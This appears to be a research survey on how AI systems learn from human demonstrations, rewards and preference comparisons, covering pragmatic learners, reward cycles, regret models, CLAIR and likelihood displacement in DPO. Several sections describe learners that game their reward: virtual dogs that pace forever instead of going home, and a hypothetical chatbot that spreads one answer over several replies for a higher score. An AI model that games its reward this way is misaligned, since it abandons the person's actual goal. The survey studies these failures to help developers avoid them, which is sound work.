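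So mistaking a literal human for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal human. The literal robot also does better in the worst case. But which robot to build also depends on how common each kind of human is. In the shortcut example, the pragmatic robot scores higher on average when more than a third of people are pedagogic.

### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected with the coloured tiles. Each robot watched a person's route, updated its beliefs about the eight reward functions and guessed the most likely one. Earlier researchers had chosen the settings of the pragmatic robot's teaching model to match these same demonstrations, so the test was fair to that robot.

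When people were only doing the task, the literal robot guessed more accurately than the pragmatic robot, as the theory predicts. It also guessed slightly more accurately when people were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the pragmatic robot gained nothing from assuming that people were teaching, even when they were trying to. The teaching itself did help, since the literal robot was most accurate when it learned from those demonstrations.

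With simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumes, the pragmatic robot did beat the literal one, so the problem must come from differences between the model and real people. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had not been teaching, or had taught only some of the time. The model of a teacher fit better than the model of a literal human for only 70% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people in the other group.

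When the simulation included this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another version, each simulated person switched between teaching and doing from one step to the next. The pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time when everyone switched equally often, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when the simulated people differed from each other as much as the real ones seemed to.

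Milli and Dragan point out that this explanation is incomplete. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one in the simulation, but with real people it did not. Something else about how people teach must also have misled it. A model of teaching can easily miss something, as the unpredicted swerves in Ho and colleagues' other experiment show.

### Why a more accurate model of people can infer worse

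Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of people did not improve its guesses. The better model, which mixed teaching and doing, predicted the teaching group's routes far more accurately than either pure model, even with only 1% of one mixed into the other.

Predicting a route from a reward function and inferring a reward function from a route are different tasks, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at one and worse at the other. Their proof is a numerical example, which is easier to follow as a story about paths. People want to reach either a left or a right goal, and a robot watches nine of them:

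| Goal | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 people | 1 person | 0 people |
| Right | 0 people | 2 people | 4 people |

Model A predicts the paths better because it matches these proportions exactly. Model B matches them for the left goal but swaps them for the right goal, predicting that two thirds of people with that goal take the middle path and one third take the right path.

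Now the robot has to infer the goals. The left and right paths reveal the goal under both models, so only the three people on the middle path matter. Under model A, the middle path is equally likely for both goals, so a robot that starts with no preference gives each person's true goal a probability of 1/2, and all three true goals together a probability of 1/8. Under model B, the robot gives the right-hand goal a probability of 2/3, so the probability for all three is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is higher than 1/8.

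Model B does better here by luck. Six of the nine people wanted the right goal, but the robot started by assuming the goals were equally common, and model B's mistake happens to offset that error. If the robot had started with the true frequencies, model A would have done better. In the tile game, the researchers decided which colours were safe, so a wrong starting belief is less likely to explain the result there.

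A model can also predict people's routes better by learning details unrelated to the reward, such as how people wander between equally good white tiles. Learning this doesn't help it infer whether orange tiles are dangerous. To find out whether a model of human teachers works, developers should therefore test the rewards it infers as well as how accurately it predicts what people do.

### Where it pays to assume a teacher

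Results from program synthesis are much more favourable to the pragmatic learner. A program synthesizer writes a program from examples of what it should do, and the examples usually fit many programs. Given "Richard Feynman" as input and "Mr Feynman" as output, one earlier system took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built a synthesizer that also accounts for why a user would have chosen the given examples. Suppose the program fills a run of neighbouring cells in a row of four, and the user shows that the two middle cells are filled. The run could be those two cells, those two plus the cell on either side, or all four cells. A literal synthesizer gives each of these four possibilities a probability of 25%. A user with a longer run in mind would probably have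 marked its ends, so the pragmatic synthesizer gives the shortest run 31%, which is enough to rank the right answer first.

In the main experiment, 48 people taught two synthesizers to draw patterns on a 7 × 7 grid by placing a few symbols. There were nearly 18,000 possible patterns. With the pragmatic synthesizer, people needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern on average, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several wrote afterwards that they had to mark only the corners or the boundary, whereas they also had to show the literal synthesizer which cells were empty. People teaching the pragmatic synthesizer were about as efficient as the ideal teacher it assumes. With the literal one, they were much less efficient than that teacher, which suggests that people expect a learner to infer more than the examples literally show.

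Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with 30 people and a set of 350 text patterns made of zeros and ones. Half of the participants could give only positive examples, and the rest could give negative ones too. The share of patterns they managed to teach was:

| Examples allowed | Pragmatic synthesizer | Literal synthesizer |
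|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 95% | 48% |
| Positive and negative | 98% | 97% |

Positive examples can never rule out a broader pattern such as "any string of zeros and ones", so people teaching the literal synthesizer needed negative examples, which they found hard to think of. The pragmatic synthesizer could work without them because it assumed that a user with a broad pattern in mind would have shown more variety. It also needed fewer examples, a median of two per pattern instead of five. The literal synthesizer was a weak baseline, though, because it picked at random among the patterns that fit. Pu and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline with a hand-made preference for simpler patterns. An ideal simulated teacher needed an average of 3.8 symbols with this baseline, compared with 3.3 with the pragmatic synthesizer.

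Both systems compare every program with every possible example, which is impractical for ordinary programming languages. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) reduces the work by treating the parts of a program as independent, and *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks.

People seem to have been teaching in all of these experiments, yet the pragmatic learner gained a lot here and nothing in the tile game. The most important difference is probably feedback. Users of the synthesizers saw a new guess after every example and could correct it, while people in the tile game never saw what a robot inferred from their routes. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, users also became more efficient with practice, because they were learning how to teach that particular learner.

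A mistaken inference is also easier to correct in program synthesis. The pragmatic synthesizer only reorders programs that fit the examples, so another example can remove a wrong guess. In the tile game, the robot had to commit to a guess after watching one route, and no route strictly ruled out any reward function. Finally, people place symbols only to inform the synthesizer, while a person crossing the tiles was also collecting points, so the pragmatic robot may have mistaken some ordinary walking for teaching.

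### Simulated teachers and learners

When the teacher is a program, a developer can make it choose demonstrations that make the goal clear. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani did this in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), using simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving the blue block achieves this but may also bring it close to red, and then a learner can't tell which block it was meant to be near. A pedagogical teacher instead moves the green block away from red and next to blue.

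The team trained this teacher by rewarding it whenever it could work out its own goal from its own movements. In a set of situations with two easily confused goals, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, and the pedagogical teacher's 9% of the time. The learners then had to infer the goal of a demonstration and learn to reach it. Multiplying their success rates on these two tasks gave the following scores:

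| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The best pairing scored four times as high as the worst when there were few demonstrations. Most of that advantage disappeared as demonstrations became plentiful, because the learner had enough data to resolve the ambiguities anyway.

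The pragmatic learner did well even with a teacher that wasn't teaching. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking because "pragmatic" means something different here. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learner gets an extra reward for acting in ways that reveal its own goals, which also makes it better at recognising the goals of others. It assumes nothing about the teacher's intentions, so it has no assumption about teaching that could be wrong. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether it had inferred the right goal, feedback that the robots in the tile game lacked.

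A smaller study by the same team comes closer to Milli and Dragan's question. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a tutor draws two coloured balls from a box to produce a sound. Purple balls are the most common but never help produce it. If the tutor avoids them five times in a row, the learner concludes that the avoidance is deliberate and that purple balls are useless. This pragmatic learner benefited when the tutor was pedagogical. Looking for signs of teaching before relying on it is a sensible compromise, although those signs are much easier to detect with three colours of ball than in a person's route across a grid.

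### People who know that they are training an AI

People may also change what they choose, not only how they demonstrate it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

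Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, some supposedly from people and some from an AI. They received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them 15 cents. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. The test results imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

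These people might have been hoping for better offers in the later session, so the second experiment added a group of 107 people whose choices would train an AI that only others would face. They rejected low offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than the 101 people in the control group. The differences from the control group were between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, larger than in the first experiment. Both training groups also accepted fewer of the fair offers, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4.

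In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers raised the financial cost of rejecting unfair offers. Some participants now trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Accepting low offers would have paid off both in the current round and later, when the AI had learned to accept low offers too. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, rather than working out what would earn them the most.

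A literal reward learner would conclude from such choices that people care more about fairness than they show when no AI is learning from them. That is a mistake if the developer wants the AI to predict how people bargain, but the altered choices may be better evidence if the developer wants it to bargain as people think it should. However, the participants in the 2023 experiments did not know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they could only guess what a rejection would teach it.

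The change in behavior can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments by the same team, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When participants later played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still played differently. A developer who wants to know how people ordinarily choose therefore can't rely on retesting the same people without the training.

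## Do people's rewards and choices mean what a reward learner assumes?

People can also teach by reacting to what a learner does, with praise, scolding or a choice between two attempts. The simplest way to build a machine that learns from praise is to have it collect as much praise as possible, like points in a game. But a person who says "good" may mean only that the last action was right, and a machine built on that meaning can behave very differently from one built to collect praise.

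### A dog that never goes home

Suppose Fido's owner wants him to walk up a path and into the house. The walk takes four steps, and the lesson ends when the fourth takes him indoors. The owner gives him biscuits worth 1 point for each step along the path and 2 points for going in. If he steps back, he gets a mild telling-off worth −0.2 points.

If Fido takes the feedback as a sign of which action is right, he learns the whole route, because every correct step earned a biscuit and no wrong one did. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he does better by staying outside. Walking straight in earns 5 points. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0.8, as often as he likes, so seven rounds earn more than the whole walk home. Impatience may not save the lesson either. If a point loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, going in from the doorstep is worth 2, while pacing for ever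 is worth

$$\frac{-0.2 + 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 3.7$$

A positive reward cycle is a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward. The owner can remove this one by rewarding only the last step, or by subtracting as much reward for a step back as a step forward adds.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), used such cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Their sign-reading learner never adds points up. It treats feedback f, on a scale from −1 to 1, as evidence about whether an action was correct:

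$$P(f \mid \text{correct}) \propto \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2f}}, \qquad P(f \mid \text{incorrect}) \propto \frac{1}{1 + e^{2f}}$$

If the learner thinks an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, praise worth 0.5 raises its belief that the action is right to 73%, a treat worth 1 raises it to 88%, and silence leaves it at 50%.

### How people reward a virtual dog

The experiments used a three-by-three grid. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were a garden to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step apiece, and responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1).

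Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment only if the participant had separately judged that a dog would accept that much punishment for that much reward. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, yielded 1.20 points on average.

Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, much as the sign-reading learner expects. Sixteen others rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise walking in either direction. Most of these sixteen had mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand, so they probably understood the task. In a follow-up with 80 people, results did not detectably differ between a purely physical scale (from shocks to biscuits) and a purely verbal one.

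None of these people saw a dog exploit a loop, and a teacher might stop rewarding steps that the pupil has mastered. So in the second set of experiments, people trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop. People still gave the loop 0.67 points on average, and 24 of 37 gave it a net reward, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015). When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, they gave the loop 0.19 points on average, which is not reliably different from zero.

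People do withdraw praise, but slowly. After that week of perfect behaviour, they still rewarded correct steps on the way to the house with 0.43 on average, close to full verbal praise. The dog might still have gained reward by pacing up and down the path, but it never tried this.

In the third set, the pupils actually learned from the feedback. Across three versions of the experiment, 540 people each spent ten short "days" training a virtual dog or child controlled by one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximized reward, and two treated feedback as signs. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as signs consistently learned to finish the walk. The reward-maximizing algorithms stayed outside to collect more praise.

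All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step and punished going backwards or into the garden. People did not switch to anything like this strategy when the algorithm they were teaching exploited their rewards. They cut their praise no faster for reward maximizers than for sign readers, and in one version they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead. Those algorithms were the best at maximizing reward, and people generally had the least success teaching them.

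Untrained people seem to start with the wrong strategy for teaching a reward maximizer and to keep it when it fails, which is a difficulty for developers. However, ten short days may be too few for a teacher to diagnose the problem, and an owner who watched Fido pace for a month might change tactics.

### Predicting the judgement instead of collecting it

Engineers ran into this problem before psychologists measured it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that early machines trained with human rewards often unlearned what they had been taught or picked up habits their trainers didn't notice.

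One early answer was TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. A TAMER learner fits a model that predicts how the person would judge each possible action, then takes the one with the best predicted judgement. It ignores any feedback that might come later, so Fido would have no reason to follow a loop. On the doorstep, he would compare 2 points for going in with −0.2 for stepping back, and go in.

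A learner who only makes predictions about single steps cannot plan. If a builder blocks the path, the learner has no reason to choose one detour over another. TAMER also works only if the person is judging actions rather than places. The sixteen people who praised every step onto the path would have taught it that going forwards and going backwards are about equally good.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, is based on the observation that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. Suppose a dog's owner values a step forward at 10 and a step back at 6. If the dog goes forward half the time, its average is 8, so a step forward gets +2 and a step back gets −2. Once it goes forward 90% of the time, its average is 9.6, and the same step forward gets only +0.4. A learner that treated this feedback as the value of the step would conclude that the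 step had lost four fifths of its value. COACH uses feedback only to make an action more or less likely, so +0.4 still makes the dog more likely to step forward, but by a smaller amount.

The slowly fading praise in the second set of experiments partly fits this account. But COACH's assumption implies that praise should fall to zero once the dog is perfect, and praise was still far from zero after a week. People probably comment on both progress and correctness. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms that allow for differences between trainers, including what a particular trainer means by giving no feedback.

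GRPO, a current training method, subtracts a group's average score from each answer's score, which is similar to the comparison that COACH assumes people make in their heads. Subtracting the average can't correct ratings that were already relative when people gave them. If raters give four out of five to an answer that is good for the current model, a four from January and a four from June reflect different standards, and a reward model trained on both will mix them.

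### More reward, or a better decision?

Asking which of two attempts is better avoids the shifting standard, but the learner still needs to know what "better" means. When people compare short clips of behaviour, most reward learners assume that they add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip that stays closer to the best available decisions. They measure the shortfall as regret:

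$$\text{regret}(A) = V(\text{start}) - \big(R(A) + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where R(A) is the reward collected in clip A, and V is the most that anyone could still earn from a given position. In both models, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips into a probability.

Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1 point. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away:

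| Clip | Reward in the clip | V at the start | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The two clips have equal reward sums, so the reward-sum model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

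To test the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known costs in dollars and then had them compare pairs of clips. The final dataset had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.57 for the regret model, which means that they typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model did better than the reward-sum model, but neither predicts individual choices well. This may be partly because the regret model assumes that people know the best moves, while the researchers designed the game so that players could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best ones.

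With small samples of the human choices, the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often than the other model, but with large samples both models always did.

### How the wrong assumption reverses a goal

A learner that wrongly assumes people judge by reward sums can learn the opposite of the person's goal. Suppose the person judges the delivery robot's clips by regret. A step towards the destination has a regret of 0, and a step away has a regret of 2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. A learner that treats these judgements as reward sums will therefore score a step towards the destination 2 points higher than a step away.

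Preference pairs never reveal the level of the scores, so if both clips have the same number of steps, the learner may add any constant to every step's score:

| | Constant 0 | Constant 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a step towards | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score for a step away | −2 | −0.5 |
| Total for one step back and one forward | −2 | +1 |
| Best plan for a reward maximizer | Deliver the parcel | Pace up and down for ever |

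The second column shows the same problem as Fido's, although this time nobody gave any praise. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that such loops explain nearly all the damage in small simulated grids. They compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, which method did better depended, as predicted, on whether the best loop gained reward overall and whether the task was meant to end.

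TAMER's rule is to take the highest-scoring action, which works here whatever the constant is, since 1.5 is higher than −0.5 just as 0 is higher than −2. For a learner that needs to plan, the training data can instead include clips that continue after delivery, when nothing more can be gained or lost. A clip in which the robot delivers and then waits has no regret, and neither does a clip with two good steps, so the learner must give them the same total. This is possible only if a good step scores 0. In the simulations, such clips brought the constant closer to zero, but not all the way.

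The two models agree when chance plays no part and both attempts start in the same place and run until the task is over. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole attempts for its simulated feedback, and accepts that this makes it harder to tell which step deserved the credit.

Regret has not replaced the older assumption. *SP3O* (2026) still describes reward sums as the usual choice and proposes a compromise between the two models. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds up predicted rewards, but also asks people why they preferred a clip. One reason is convenience. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that learning a reward function is simpler with reward sums, and that much research already builds on them. A learner that computes regret has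 to work out the best possible behaviour again each time its reward estimate changes.

### What this means for chatbots

Much of the disagreement disappears when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The best available answer is the same for both, so it cancels, just as the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in DPO. The remaining disagreement is about whether raters consider how an answer affects the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question doesn't help the user immediately, but it may be the best response if it makes the next answer much better.

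According to Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper, developers of systems such as ChatGPT had trained them as if each reply were a separate decision. This seems odd if the scores are rewards, which should add up over a conversation. But if people choose by regret, picking the best-scoring reply each time is right, which may explain why a doubtful assumption did so little harm.

The protection would disappear if a developer used the same scores to maximize a total over many turns. If an ordinary reply scores above zero, a chatbot could get a higher total by spreading one answer over five replies than by giving it at once. This is an extrapolation from the grids, but preference pairs also don't determine the constant added to every score.

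*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters compare answers with better alternatives they imagine, and proposes a regret-based training method similar to DPO. This is a plausible account of how raters judge answers, but they may also be trying to teach.

Suppose one chatbot answer is accurate but flatters the user, and another is frank but a little vague. Someone judging which answer is better may pick the accurate one, while someone tired of the chatbot's flattery may pick the frank one to discourage it. A reward model can't distinguish the second choice from a judgment that the frank answer is better, and would learn from it that frankness is worth more than accuracy.

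Nobody seems to have tested how often raters do this. Ho and colleagues' participants knew that their dogs and children were virtual, but the researchers did not test how people teach a learner described as a robot or an AI. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that takes nothing from the offender to work as well as one that does, if it communicates clearly, but they studied punishment between people. The bargainers who gave up money to teach an AI fairness knew they were training an AI, but they were responding to offers, not comparing answers.

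Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives all raters the same pairs of answers, but first shows half of them a series of flattering replies from the same chatbot. Flattery might also change people's choices by annoying them, so the researchers would tell some raters in each half that their choices will train the chatbot and tell the rest that they will not. If the earlier replies change choices mainly among raters who think they are training the chatbot, those raters are using their choices to teach it.

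## Should the two answers in a preference pair be nearly alike?

A developer who asks people to compare answers has to decide which two answers to put side by side. The case for near misses suggests that they should be as alike as possible, yet some developers throw out "hard pairs" because training on them seems to do harm. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a pair can be hard in at least three ways. Suppose a user says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 6, when it is 12:

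| The two answers | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| are alike in wording | "No, it's 12." | "No, it is 12." |
| are close in quality | "No, it's 12, because 84 = 7 × 12 and 36 = 3 × 12." | "Not quite. List the divisors of both numbers, and the largest one on both lists is 12." |
| differ in one decisive feature | "No, it's 12, because 84 = 7 × 12 and 36 = 3 × 12." | "Yes, it's 6, because 84 = 14 × 6 and 36 = 6 × 6." |

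These properties overlap, but none implies the others. The two correct explanations are about equally good and share few words. The explanations with the answers 12 and 6 share most of their words, but one is right and the other wrong. A finding about pairs that are hard in one way may therefore not apply to pairs that are hard in another.

### Making pairs by revision

Two answers written separately usually differ in length, tone, structure and content, and a preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes CLAIR, a method for reducing these differences. A stronger model improves an answer from the model in training while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the preferred one.

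In one CLAIR pair, the original answer said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected this to three. The revision also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, because the instructions asked for clearer and more engaging answers as well as correct ones. CLAIR's pairs are therefore less closely matched than Winston's near misses.

The team used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model in training and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo as the reviser. They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They also compared DPO with a loss of their own, APO-zero. The gains below are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers:

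| How the pairs were made | Word overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and a revision of it (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Two answers from the model, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Two answers from other models | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| The model's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The best result closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. The top and bottom rows are the most useful to compare, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both. When the team trained Llama only to copy those answers, the revisions improved it by 0.65 points, compared with 2.45 for the fresh answers. CLAIR's advantage therefore probably came from the contrast within each pair rather than from better preferred answers.

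The size of the advantage is less certain. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, and CLAIR with APO-zero gained an average of 2.93 points across all 18. On a later version of the benchmark, the best gains were 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for judged pairs of the model's own answers. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, the judged pairs did better than CLAIR.

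CLAIR also gained almost nothing with DPO in the first test. APO-zero differs from DPO in how it treats the two answers:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_l)\big)$$

As in DPO, g(y) measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. DPO always pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength. With APO-zero, each push weakens as that answer's likelihood moves away from its starting value. If βg is still 0 for the preferred answer but has fallen to −3 for the rejected one, the upward push is more than five times as strong as the downward one.

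### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer with probability 60% and the rejected one with probability 30%. If training reduces these to 30% and 3%, the preferred answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, but the combined probability of all other answers rises from 10% to 67%.

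Training a model on a preference pair can make the preferred answer less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one. To find out where the probability goes, they trained small open models to give one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 99% to 3%, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

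To see how this happens, it helps to know how a language model picks a word. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and has another list, W, for each possible next word. The score of a word z is the product W_z · h, and its probability grows exponentially with that score. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which changes the score of every word z in proportion to

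$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

Whatever the two words have in common cancels in the subtraction. Imagine, for simplicity, that the words differ only on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points towards agreement. A training step of size 0.5 has these effects:

| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
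|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | −1.0 | 50% |
| Never | 10% | −1.5 | 4% |
| Yes | 10% | +1.0 | 46% |

The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but it has in effect learned to "be less negative". The example leaves out the changes that training makes to the words' own lists, which favour "No". Razin and colleagues include these changes in their analysis and prove that the downward pressure on the preferred word's probability increases with the similarity of the two words' lists, and with how well the lists of other likely words match the difference between those two lists.

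For longer answers, the similarity of the model's internal states matters too. If S₊ is the sum of the values of h over the preferred answer and S₋ the sum over the rejected one, Razin and colleagues score a pair by

$$\text{CHES} = S_+ \cdot S_- - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers as more alike. To test the score, the team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop, so similar wording is a poor warning sign of it.

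CHES also depends on length, because almost all the products between internal states are positive. If every product were 1, a pair with a 100-word preferred answer and a 150-word rejected one would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths reversed, it would score −7,500. The team therefore adjusted the score for length before using it to filter data.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

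In Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment, the models were already fairly safe, and the only aim of training was to make them refuse more unsafe requests. The team had each model generate two answers to every request. They preferred refusals to harmful answers, and a reward model chose between answers of the same type. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

After DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of two harmful answers, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. Pairs with one answer of each type tended to have lower CHES scores, and training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that trains the model to copy the preferred answers also prevented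 the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

Real datasets contain many pairs with little difference to learn from. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers were "Female." A model learns nothing from such a pair under DPO, because the gap between identical answers is always zero. In another pair, the answers differed mainly in whether they called Dan "the protagonist". With a Llama model, they found that a small change that makes the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely for 71.4% of test pairs. They address this by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below 1, which makes the preferred answers more likely but also narrows the gap between the two.

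Similar answers in different pairs may add to the problem. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. But after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to related answers, since an update for one also affects the others. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with a single pair, but over longer training, so similarity within pairs and similarity across pairs could both contribute.

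The shared part of a preference pair cancels, and the difference that remains can explain both CLAIR's success and the failed refusal training. In a CLAIR pair, that difference is mostly a correction or an improvement. Two refusals may differ only in tone, and a model can become less stern by refusing less often.

The choice of loss also matters. With DPO, CLAIR's pairs did no better than judged pairs of the model's own answers on either version of MixEval-Hard. We would expect this result from displacement, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO tended to lower the probability of preferred answers later in training. This evidence is indirect, though. A better test would be to compute CHES scores for CLAIR's pairs and check whether the high-scoring pairs account for the poor results under DPO.

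A falling probability is also not always a bad sign. In the dataset of answers from other models, about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama. The loss that worked best on those pairs was designed to make both answers less likely.

### Answers of nearly equal quality

The label is less reliable when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the worse answer 45% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.2. But close comparisons can show how people trade one good quality against another, as the routes with steps and rugs did.

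Many developers discard such pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by validation loss, which is high when a model does badly on a pair that was not in its training data. In their experiments with four models, training on the difficult pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4%. But the loss may be high because the answers are nearly equal, because the label is wrong, or because the distinction is too hard for the model.

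*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty more directly, by the gap between the ratings that AI judges gave the two answers. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the gap is less than one point. The team split the dataset into three levels of difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained a Llama model on each set with DPO. The smaller the gap in its training pairs, the worse a model did on AlpacaEval.

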